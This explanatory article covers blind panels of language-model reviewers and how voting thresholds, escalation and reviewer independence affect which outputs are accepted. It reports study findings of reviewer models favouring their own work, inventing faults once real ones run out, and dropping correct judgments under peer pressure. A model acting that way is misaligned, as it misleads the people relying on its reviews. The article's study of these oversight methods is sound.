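# Checking language model outputs with panels of independent blind reviewers and confidence thresholds

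## What a blind review panel is and how it decides

A blind review panel checks the work of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Several other model instances judge the same piece of work, and none is shown what the others wrote or the conversation that produced the work. A fixed rule then combines their judgments to decide whether to use the work, throw it out, or hand it to a person. Panels are appealing because models now write code and reports faster than people can read them.

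Suppose a shop's website lists its products ten to a page. To find the number of pages, the program divides the number of products by ten and drops the remainder, so 43 products get four pages and the last three are never shown. A developer asks a model for a fix, and the model changes the code to add one to the result, so 43 products now get five pages. The model is the *generator*, and the changed code is the output under review.

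The system sends the output to a *panel* of five *reviewers*. Each reviewer is a fresh run of a model that receives the bug report, the changed code and an instruction to judge whether the change is correct. Each returns a *verdict*, approve or reject, with its reasons. Four reviewers approve the fix. The fifth rejects it because a shop with exactly 40 products will now get five pages, the last of them empty. The system's rule is to accept a fix with four or more approvals, reject one with one or none, and send anything in between to the developer. Four approvals meet the *acceptance threshold*, so the fix goes live, and shops with 40 products get the empty page that the fifth reviewer correctly predicted.

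With the threshold at five, the same votes would have sent the fix to the developer, who could have tried 40 products and seen the fault in a minute. Sending an undecided case to a person or a stronger model is called *escalation*. The share of cases that the system accepts or rejects itself is its *coverage*. A stricter threshold usually lets fewer errors through but lowers coverage. Ullah and Serwadda (2026) found this tradeoff for database queries in *Vibe Coding on Trial*. They built panels of one to six open models, accepted a query only if every member approved it, and left the rest to human review. Some single reviewers accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones.

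Reviewers can also return a confidence score. A *confidence gate* acts on a verdict only when that score meets a threshold. In *More with Less* (2026), a study of translating scientific code to run in parallel, a single reviewer model gave a pass or fail and a confidence score for each of 999 outputs. Only 57 scored below 0.8, so a gate at 0.8 would have decided 942 cases, a coverage of 94.3%, and left few enough for people to check by hand. A model that is confident even when it is wrong can also produce high coverage, and the count of scores alone can't rule that out.

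*Blind review* means that a reviewer sees neither the other reviewers' work nor the conversation that produced the output. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, meets the second condition by opening a new session that contains only the finished output and a standard review prompt, not the instructions the generator received. Ullah and Serwadda's reviewers do see the original request and the database layout, because they need to know the question to judge whether a query answers it. Some designs also hide which model wrote the output, as in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), where three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored diagnoses separately and the researchers took the mean of the three scores.

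People in the field call all of this "verification". *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) finds the word applied to a model's criticism of its own work, to confidence estimates and to formal proof. It separates checks carried out by ordinary program code, such as a compiler or a test run, from judgments by a model. A test gives the same result every time, but it misses any fault that its author did not think to test for. A proof checker, software that goes through a formal proof step by step, gives the firmest result, but *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out that even this result holds only relative to the formal statement and to a trusted checker. The statement may still not express what somebody meant. A panel of models gives the least firm result. In the shop case, a single run of the program with 40 products is stronger evidence than the panel's four approvals, which are opinions.

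### Two errors, and what the user sees

A reviewer's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs it passes, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs it rejects. The same two rates apply to a whole panel once a rule has combined its votes.

Some model reviewers mostly pass wrong answers, while others mostly reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noise in automatic checkers, cites one language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another checker, tested on different material, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which a label like "accurate" or "inaccurate" would hide.

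Both rates also depend on somebody knowing which outputs are right. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models judge short programs, each model on its own. Asked for a verdict alone, they seemed to reject 10.6% of the correct programs. Farrag then looked for inputs on which the supposedly correct programs failed, and found 79 of them defective. On the corrected labels the false rejection rate was 3.7% and the false acceptance rate 1.0%. A good part of the apparent error had been reviewers spotting real faults. (The corrected figure may be a little kind to the models, because the search concentrated on programs that they had rejected.)

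Even a perfectly measured false acceptance rate is not what a user experiences. The user sees only accepted outputs and wants to know how many of those are wrong. This is the *accepted-error rate*, and it depends on how many outputs were wrong before anyone reviewed them. Suppose a panel passes 5% of wrong outputs, rejects 10% of right ones, and decides every case itself. Here is what it does with 1,000 outputs from three generators of different quality:

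| Wrong outputs among the 1,000 | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accepted-error rate | Right outputs among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 810 | 5 | 0.6% | 90 of 185 |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5.3% | 50 of 525 |
| 900 | 90 | 45 | 33.3% | 10 of 865 |

The panel is the same in every row. With the first generator a user meets one error in 163 accepted outputs, and with the last, one in three. In general, if *w* is the share of wrong outputs before review, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

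accepted-error rate = *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)).

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* works through a harsher case that might arise in a search for rare security flaws. Only 1% of the reports are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct reports and rejects 99% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 reports, it accepts 9 correct ones and about 10 false ones, so fewer than half of the accepted reports are correct.

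The last column of the table shows the opposite trend. When most outputs are right, many of the rejections are mistakes. In Farrag's figures for reviewers that had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, about 35% of rejections are of correct code if 10 programs in 100 are buggy, and about 12% are if 30 in 100 are buggy. A developer may therefore find the same reviewer's alarms mostly useful on one project and tiresome on a better-written one.

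The table assumes that the panel's two error rates stay the same when the generator changes, but they can change too. Ullah and Serwadda found that the same panel could separate right from wrong queries very well for one generator and poorly for another. Moving a panel to a new generator can therefore change the accepted-error rate by changing both the number of wrong outputs and how well the panel catches them.

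### Approving an output, confirming an objection

In the shop case the panel voted on the fix. It could instead have voted on the fifth reviewer's claim that 40 products produce an empty page. The procedure would be much the same, with separate reviewers, votes and a threshold. But a higher threshold lets fewer faults through when a panel approves outputs, and more when it confirms objections, because the panel then rejects more objections, including some that describe real faults.

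In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used an objection panel to check alleged errors in 565 medical notes that three commercial AI products had drafted from consultations. A model proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then received each remaining alleged error with the full note and transcript, and were instructed to refute it wherever a refutation was defensible. The panel kept the 618 alleged errors that both models upheld, or that a third model upheld when the first two disagreed.

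A physician on the research team, who did not know how the panel had voted, then judged 21 of the allegations it had confirmed and upheld 20. The physician also judged nine allegations that the panel had rated as important but refused to confirm, and found that all nine were genuine errors. Confirmation by this panel was therefore good evidence of an error, but a refusal did little to show that the note was sound. Fox and colleagues attribute the refusals to the standard they had set, which let the models dismiss an error as immaterial or as a matter of documentation custom. When they changed only the instruction given to one of the models, making it lenient, that model confirmed 79.0% of the allegations in a sample of the notes, up from 9.3%.

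"No confirmed objections" should not be read as "approved", because the reviewers may have missed the right objection or the panel may have rejected it. Some toolmakers make this distinction themselves. In Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin, five reviewers look for problems, and the tool posts only findings that score at least 80 out of 100 for confidence. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which describes a related managed service, states that approving the change remains a human decision.

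### Voting on answers, and debate

People also confuse panels with *self-consistency*, in which one model answers the same question many times and the most common answer wins. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took 40 answers per question and raised one model's score on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. There are no reviewers in this method because the answers themselves are the votes, and it needs answers that a program can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Two good fixes for the shop's website might share almost no code, so counting identical fixes wouldn't work. Reviewers can approve or reject any kind of output, so a panel can count their verdicts instead. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) also relies on this. Its reviewers each check a different aspect of an output, and their true-or-false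 approvals are easy to add up even when they come from unrelated models.

A drawback of voting on verdicts is that wrong votes can't split. When models vote on answers, the wrong votes can scatter over many answers, and the right answer may win with well under half of the total. A verdict on a given output can be wrong in only one way, so all mistaken reviewers cast the same vote, and they always win a majority vote if they are the majority.

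*Debate* removes the separation between reviewers. In the version studied in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), each model first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own, for one or more rounds, before a final vote. *Debate or Vote* compares this with a plain vote on the first answers, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. With one model, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single copy, 76.9% for the plain vote and 73.8% for the best form of debate. With another, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Most of the benefit came from voting on several answers, and debate often lost some of it.

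These were small models answering questions, so the result applies to reviewers only by analogy. Debate could well have helped in the shop case, since any reviewer who read the remark about 40 products could have checked it quickly. But once reviewers have read one another's opinions, some may approve because others did, so five approvals can no longer be treated as five separate pieces of evidence.

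### Where the idea comes from

The case for counting independent votes goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group must settle a question with one right and one wrong answer, each member is right more often than not, and the members vote independently. Then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If each member is wrong more often than not, a larger group does worse. Engineers later applied a similar idea to software. In N-version programming, which Avizienis described in 1985, several independently written versions of a program run side by side and the system combines their results, so a fault in one version need not make the whole system fail, provided the other versions do not share it.

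*Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) used a strong language model instead of people to rate chatbots' answers. *Replacing judges with juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed replacing one expensive judge with a panel of smaller, more varied models. Supporters of such panels appeal to Condorcet, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) objects that the panels don't meet his condition of independence, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Grading chatbots can tolerate a fair number of bad verdicts because only the average over many answers matters. A bad verdict matters more when the panel is deciding whether to accept one particular output. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore examines when a panel's agreement stops being reliable evidence, and sends the risky acceptances to a check against outside sources.

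## Keeping reviewers separate from the author and from each other

In the shop case, each reviewer saw only the bug report and the changed code. Whoever sets up a panel has to decide item by item what to show reviewers, because anything hidden to prevent bias might also have helped them. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four kinds of independence. A reviewer has context independence if it doesn't see the conversation that produced the output, and temporal independence if it reviews once, with no memory of earlier rounds. It has structural independence if it doesn't work under the generator, and model independence if it is a different model, usually from another company. Song treats hiding the original request as a separate choice that can be combined with any of these.

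### The conversation and the author's name

The usual reason for hiding the conversation is *anchoring*, the pull of an earlier statement on a later judgment. A model that has just written some code has often written its reasons too, and those are still in its input when somebody asks whether the code is right. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle errors in their own output and in outside text. It finds an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, made up of errors that models correct in outside text but not in their own. Inserting a word of correction into the model's output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could recognise most of these errors when prompted to look.

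In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the code the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. Models wrote patches for software bugs and rated them for correctness, either in the same reply or in a new session where the patch appeared in the user's message. Ratings from new sessions scored 0.99 for separating working patches from failing ones, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Ratings from the same reply scored 0.89, mainly because failing patches got higher ratings. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its own. The bias was much weaker, or absent, for code that another model or a person had written.

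But the conversation can contain information the reviewer needs. Suppose the developer told the generator that the shop shows an advertisement after the last product. A shop with 40 products then has 41 items to display and needs five pages, so the fix is right and the fifth reviewer's objection is wrong. A blind reviewer can't know this unless somebody copies it into the bug report.

Hiding the author's name is meant to prevent *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own work more highly than others rate it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, presented without names and in random order. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models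 ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three places for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Hiding names therefore did almost nothing to prevent self-preference, presumably because the models were responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated one another's selections. Self-preference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each reviewer, and excluded two reviewers that gave nearly everything the same scores. Bias returned when the selections were labelled. Those labelled as the reviewer's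 own got about 4.9 out of 7, and those labelled as another model's got about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. The medical study, by contrast, found only a small effect of names. One difference is that its reviewers could compare eight answers side by side, while Chae and colleagues showed one selection at a time.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that some measured self-preference may also come from inability, since a reviewer may favour its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. The paper proposes checking whether the reviewer favours an equally able model's wrong answer just as much. Ansari and colleagues control for differences in quality by holding the answer fixed, but they don't yet have doctors' rankings to show whether the author or the other seven models judged better.

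Hiding the generator's name is still sensible, since the reviewer loses little and labels no longer have an effect, but it can't remove a reviewer's preference for a style. To address that preference, a panel has to leave out the model that generated the output, or at least use it for only one of the reviewers. Closely related models may be a problem too, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies them separately by never letting a model score its own outputs.

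### Earlier reviews and the original request

A reviewer that reads an earlier review may defer to it. Song describes a pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. Job titles alone can have some effect. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed models the answers of six invented colleagues who disagreed with one another. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers, and 20.6% when one colleague had a title such as "team leader".

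A reviewer who sees earlier reviews can skip known faults and check whether they have been fixed. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested a setup in which the reviewer questioned the author and then reviewed again. This setup found somewhat more of the real errors but produced 62% more false findings. Some reviewers made up faults once they had run out of real ones, and others began to criticise the questions and answers instead of the work. Reviewers who repeated the review without seeing anything from the first round did even worse, so at least part of the problem came from asking for another review, and hiding the earlier one does not solve it.

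One argument for hiding the original request is that a reviewer who sees a list of requirements may check only those. But a reviewer without the request can't tell whether the output fulfills it. In the shop case, the reviewer might still notice the empty page at 40 products, but a flawless repair to the wrong part of the website would look fine.

### Song's experiment

Song compared most of these choices on the same 30 pieces of work, written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in all, such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing parts. Song ran each of ten kinds of review three times on every piece, for 900 sessions in total. A program compared the reviewers' findings with the planted errors by location and keywords.

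The table gives the results as percentages. *Recall* is the share of planted errors that a review found, and *precision* is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. *F1* combines the two in a single score that is high only when both are high.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and output | 38.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Output only | 39.8 | 27.5 | 32.1 |
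| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Output only | 29.3 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude, new session | Output only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Output only | 23.9 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and output | 24.9 | 30.6 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and output | 20.0 | 35.1 | 24.0 |
| Claude, new session | Request and output | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
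| Claude, same session, second pass | Conversation and first review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

A fresh session scored 28.6% and an ordinary review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Only the second pass in the same session did significantly worse than the fresh session. These results support hiding the conversation less strongly than Khullar and colleagues' results do, and the way Song planted the errors may explain part of the gap. The generator inserted them in separate sessions after writing the originals, so a model reviewing in its original conversation was looking for errors it had not made there. Khullar and colleagues found the bias strongest for what a model had just written itself.

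Hiding the request raised F1 by two or three points for the two Gemini models and made no difference to GPT-5.4's average. Song did not test these changes for significance, and the gain for Gemini Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. GPT-5.4's score on code fell from 37.2% to 29.8%, while its score on scripts rose from 15.4% to 25.8%. On these figures, hiding the request from a code reviewer seems more likely to hurt than help.

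Song also measured how many errors two reviews find together. In the first run, one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, both without the request, found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). This difference was significant, but GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer here. On the 29 pieces where the mixed pair could be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair 76, which is not a significant difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the second model helped because it was different or because it was better. Adding Gemini Pro as a third reviewer raised the mixed pair's share only to 58.0%.

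Outside models also raise false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. These gaps caused about 9% of the outside reviewers' false findings, most often a claim that one of the generator's tools or features did not exist.

Song reports several weaknesses in the data. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output. Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. An earlier version of the work reported a significant advantage for the fresh session over the ordinary same-session review, and that advantage returns if the excluded run is included. Across the runs, the two kinds of pair ranged from 44.7% to 56.7% and from 30.0% to 42.7%, so the 56.7% and 42.7% figures are the highest for each kind. Many of Claude's fresh reviews were in English while the answer key was in Korean, so the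 matching program may have missed some of their correct findings. When Song repeated the comparison of pairs on public data from another benchmark, mixing models gave no detectable gain.

### When reviewers read each other

Choi and colleagues model each debater's belief as an urn of coloured balls to explain why debate did no better than a plain vote in *Debate or Vote*. Each colour stands for a possible answer, and the probability that a debater gives an answer equals that colour's share of the balls. After reading the others' answers, the debater adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

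Say that six of a debater's ten balls stand for the right answer, and that it reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average it adds three right balls and two wrong ones, and ends with nine right balls out of 15, which is 60% again. In general, if a debater has *A* balls and a belief *p* in the right answer, and reads *n* answers from debaters whose average belief is also *p*, its expected belief afterwards is

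(*Ap* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Individual debates may move towards or away from the truth, but average accuracy stays the same. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the five debaters' average accuracy barely changed from round to round.

The proof assumes that every ball weighs the same, so a right answer with a good argument has no more influence than a wrong answer with a bad one. Choi and colleagues also tried a debate in which any model that reached the right answer kept it. This method requires the answer key, so it can't be used in practice, but it raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. Two practical substitutes, which used the previous round's majority as a guide, raised average accuracy for two-round debate from 73.3% to about 76.3%,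 still slightly below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

Models also follow opinions that come with no argument. In *conformity* tests, a model answers alone, reads scripted answers from supposed peers, and answers again. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran such tests on 23 open models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models gave up 22.8% of their right answers to broad exam questions and 71.0% of those to short factual ones. A single wrong peer overturned 11.2% of the exam answers.

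Peers can also correct mistakes, but Qu and colleagues found this effect weaker than that of misleading peers in four small models. Models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the group was divided and 62.9% when it was unanimously wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the group was divided and 51.5% when it was unanimously right. The comparison slightly disadvantages the helpful peers, who gave no reasons and were trying to correct answers to what were probably harder questions. The models also differed widely, with unanimous wrong peers overturning 95.5% of one model's right answers and 18.4% of another's.

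Models are also influenced by who their peers are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told models that they and their peers belonged to groups, some as arbitrary as "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Models adopted a wrong majority's answer 13.3% of the time without labels, 16.7% when the majority came from their own group, and 7.6% when it came from the other. A lone peer with the right answer didn't reliably help. When that peer came from the other group, models followed their own group's wrong majority even more often, 21.4% of the time. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. If reviewers must talk to each other, it seems wise to hide who is speaking. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) gives examples of debaters that paid more attention to the arguments once they no longer knew whose they were.

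None of these tests had reviewers vote on a piece of work. Still, if the fifth reviewer in the shop case had read four approvals before voting, it might well have dropped its correct objection.

### What discussion can pass on

Discussion could equally have saved the shop, because the fifth reviewer had found a fact that the others could check. In the separate vote, this fact counted as one opinion against four.

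In line with this, *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate gained more when a right answer was already among the first proposals and had more room to spread. Debate can do little if nobody starts with the right answer. Theory also allows for gains from debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses Choi and colleagues' result alongside an earlier proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under other assumptions. Two further papers break the martingale by giving right answers more influence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives more weight to confident answers, which works if confident answers are more likely to be right, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models so that their private criticism of what they read tends towards the truth.

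Telling a model to stand firm is a poor substitute for keeping reviewers separate. Hussain and Nielbo tested several instructions of this kind, and every one that made models keep more of their right answers also made them refuse more corrections. The strongest published method, which asks the model to reflect, raised the share of right answers kept on the exam questions by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of corrections accepted by 15.3 points. Asking a model to work through the question step by step raised both shares, by 7.2 and 9.6 points respectively, but only in subjects where the models could derive the answer themselves. In other subjects, it also made models keep more right answers but accept fewer corrections.

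This suggests sharing evidence that a reviewer can check but withholding the votes. A panel can first collect separate verdicts, then send any concrete objection to fresh reviewers without saying how many others agreed with it. Where possible, it is better to test the objection with a program. The reviewers who receive the objection are no longer independent of the one who raised it, but judging a specific claim about 40 products is much easier than searching the whole fix for faults.

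### Giving each reviewer a different question

Giving reviewers different tasks also keeps them from duplicating each other's work. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du use *aspect verifiers*, which are ordinary language models told to check one aspect of an output, such as its mathematics, logic or facts, and answer true or false. The instructions also set a method, such as going through the output step by step or trying extreme cases. The researchers made 20 of these reviewers from two inexpensive models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, and for each subject kept the set that did best on trial questions.

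Their procedure, *BoN-MAV*, combines these reviewers with "best-of-*n*" sampling, in which a generator produces several answers and a checker chooses one. The generator writes *n* answers, usually 16. Every reviewer approves or rejects every answer, and the system picks the answer with the most approvals. An answer's score is simply

number of approvals / number of reviewers.

Given 16 answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash to each competition mathematics problem, BoN-MAV chose a correct one 66.0% of the time. Picking the most common answer gave 59.0%, and using a model trained to score answers gave 61.7%. Across eight generators and four subjects, BoN-MAV usually beat picking the most common answer, though less reliably with the strongest generator. On programming problems, GPT-4o scored 92% with BoN-MAV and 94% with a single unchecked answer.

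The panel helped even when the reviewers and the generator were the same model. GPT-4o mini, checking its own answers to the mathematics problems, went from 69% to 76%. Self-preference does less harm here than in ordinary review, because all the candidates come from the same model and a general preference for its style favours none of them. A panel that has to accept or reject a single output lacks this protection. BoN-MAV has no acceptance threshold and always picks an answer, even if all 16 are wrong, so these results don't measure its false acceptance rate.

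It is less clear how much of the gain comes from asking reviewers different questions. Lifshitz and colleagues compared their varied panels with the best single reviewer, asked the same number of times. The varied panels won seven of eight comparisons, but on the larger question set they led by only 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. On the smaller set, of 100 questions, the results ranged from an eight-point win to a six-point loss. The varied panels also mixed two models and several checking methods, so their lead can't be attributed solely to asking reviewers different questions.

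Song later compared the effects of changing the reviewer's viewpoint and changing the model in a small security audit of two software libraries. Three models each reviewed the code as an attacker, a defender and a system designer. On average, two reviews by the same model from different viewpoints shared 22.8% of their combined findings, while reviews by two models with the same viewpoint shared 15.2%. Changing the viewpoint did produce different findings, but changing the model produced somewhat more variety. Nobody checked whether the findings were real faults, so some of the variety may have come from reviewers' mistakes.

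Narrow questions also mean that a reviewer can answer its own question correctly and still approve a wrong solution. *Multi-Agent Verification* gives an example in which the problem has no units, so the reviewer that checks unit conversions finds no errors and approves a wrong solution. If only the reviewer that checks arithmetic can see the mistake, the others may outvote it under a simple count of approvals.

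## Turning separate verdicts into one decision

In the shop case four reviewers were wrong and one was right, and the fix went live because the system required only four approvals. Most panels use this type of rule, accepting an output if at least *k* of *n* reviewers approve it. Under unanimity *k* equals *n*, and under a majority it is just over half of *n*. A *minority veto* rejects an output if a set number of reviewers, fewer than half the panel, object to it. If every reviewer votes, a veto by two out of five is the same as requiring four approvals.

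### Counting approvals

Suppose each reviewer approves a certain kind of output with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of at least *k* approvals is the binomial sum

P(at least *k* of *n* approve) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with *j* running from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick the *j* reviewers who approve. The formula has two uses. For right outputs, *p* is 1 − *pᵣ*, where *pᵣ* is a single reviewer's false rejection rate. For wrong outputs, *p* is *pₐ*, its false acceptance rate. Independence here means that once you know whether the output is right, one reviewer's vote tells you nothing more about another's. Real models share errors, and in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* a majority of nine was right 72.0% of the time where independent votes would have given about 94%, so the figures below describe an ideal panel.

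Suppose a generator gets 20% of its outputs wrong (*e* = 0.2), and each reviewer passes 30% of wrong outputs (*pₐ* = 0.3) and rejects 10% of right ones (*pᵣ* = 0.1).

| Rule | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90.0% | 30.0% | 7.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 47.2% | 10.6% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 99.1% | 16.3% | 3.9% |
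| 4 of 5 (veto by two) | 91.9% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 59.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Requiring a majority of five reviewers to approve an output keeps nearly all the correct outputs and halves the errors that a single reviewer would let through. Requiring all five to approve removes almost all the errors but rejects 41% of the correct outputs. Requiring four approvals out of five lets through about as many errors as requiring three out of three, but it accepts 92% of the correct outputs instead of 73%. Adding reviewers doesn't help under every rule, since requiring only two approvals out of five is worse than asking one reviewer.

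### Condorcet's theorem and unequal reviewers

In its exact form, Condorcet's theorem assumes an odd number of independent voters, each with the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, every added pair of voters makes the majority more reliable. If *p* is exactly one half, adding voters doesn't change the majority's reliability, and if *p* is below one half, a single voter is the best choice.

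A reviewer has two error rates, so the condition has to hold separately for right outputs and wrong outputs. It does in the example, where reviewers recognise 90% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones. Reviewers that recognise 96% of right outputs but only 25% of wrong ones would look accurate overall if most outputs were right. But one such reviewer would pass 75% of the wrong outputs, and a majority vote of five would pass 90%.

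Equal votes are also a poor choice when some reviewers are better than others. *Nitzan–Paroush weights*, named after two economists who published them in 1982, give the best rule for independent voters whose accuracies are known. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) sets it out, each voter's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right:

weight = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

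A reviewer that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so it takes four of the weaker reviewers to outvote the stronger one. A reviewer that guesses gets zero. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weights for language models choosing between two answers. It also proves that a plain majority is best when all the voters are equally accurate, so five runs of one model need no weights.

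These weights treat an approval and a rejection from the same reviewer as equally informative, which they aren't when the reviewer's two error rates differ. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that the output is right by (1 − *pᵣ*) / *pₐ*, which is 3 in the example, and a rejection multiplies them by *pᵣ* / (1 − *pₐ*), which is one seventh. Before review, the odds that an output is right are 4 to 1. They rise to 972 to 1 after five approvals and 46 to 1 after four approvals and one rejection, but fall to 2.2 to 1 after three approvals and two rejections. An output approved by a 3–2 vote is therefore wrong 31% of the time, compared with an average of 3.9% for all outputs approved by majority vote.

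Close votes are less reliable on real panels too. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 short programs. The majority was right 82.4% of the time overall, but 62.1% of the time when the vote was 4 to 3. Letting a partial run of each program's tests decide the 4–3 votes raised overall accuracy to 85.6% while using the tests on only 16.2% of programs. The best single reviewer was more accurate, at 87.2%, as were the partial tests alone, at 87.6%. The tests had an advantage, though, because they came from the same set that defined which programs were correct. Equal voting gave a reviewer with 58.5% accuracy as much influence as the best one. Part of the accuracy gap between those two reviewers arose because 80.4% of the programs were correct, so a lenient reviewer could score well without any skill. After Shu allowed for this, a smaller difference in skill remained.

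### When a strict rule is worth its cost

If accepting a wrong output does *c* times as much harm as discarding a right one, the panel should accept an output only when the odds that it is right are better than *c* to 1. In the example, three approvals out of five are enough if the two mistakes are equally harmful. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as harmful, the panel needs four approvals, and if it is a hundred times as harmful, the panel needs all five.

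A strict rule therefore makes sense for a change to a payment system or a step on which much later work depends, especially if it is easy to try again. It is wasteful where mistakes are easy to undo or the generator is already good. If only 2% of outputs were wrong, the unanimous panel would still reject 41% of the right ones, and about 95% of its rejections would be good work. The odds that an output was right would start at 49 to 1, and four approvals would raise them to 567 to 1, so even the hundredfold harm would no longer justify requiring unanimity.

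Escalation avoids some of this waste. With the example's error rates, the shop's rule would accept 741 of 1,000 outputs, six of them wrong, and reject 106, nearly all of them wrong. Coverage is 85%. The developer would review the other 153, which have two or three approvals. More than half of these (88) are wrong, and 65 are right. Without escalation, the shop would reject those 65 right outputs.

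### Requiring every reviewer to approve

Many systems respond to a rejection by asking the generator for another attempt, and repeat this until one passes. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate how much computation this takes when *t* reviewers check each attempt and all must approve. They assume that attempts are independent, that error rates are the same for every attempt, and that the reviewers' verdicts are independent of one another given whether the attempt is right.

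Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. It is right and passes every check with probability

*A* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *pᵣ*)ᵗ,

it is wrong and passes every check with probability

*B* = *e* *pₐ*ᵗ,

and otherwise the panel rejects it. Rejected attempts disappear, so the accepted-error rate is *B* / (*A* + *B*). Dividing *B* by *A* gives the odds that an accepted output is wrong:

accepted-error odds = (*e* / (1 − *e*)) × (*pₐ* / (1 − *pᵣ*))ᵗ.

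In the example, the odds of an error start at 1 to 4, and each reviewer multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. The odds fall to 1 to 108 after three reviewers and 1 to 972 after five.

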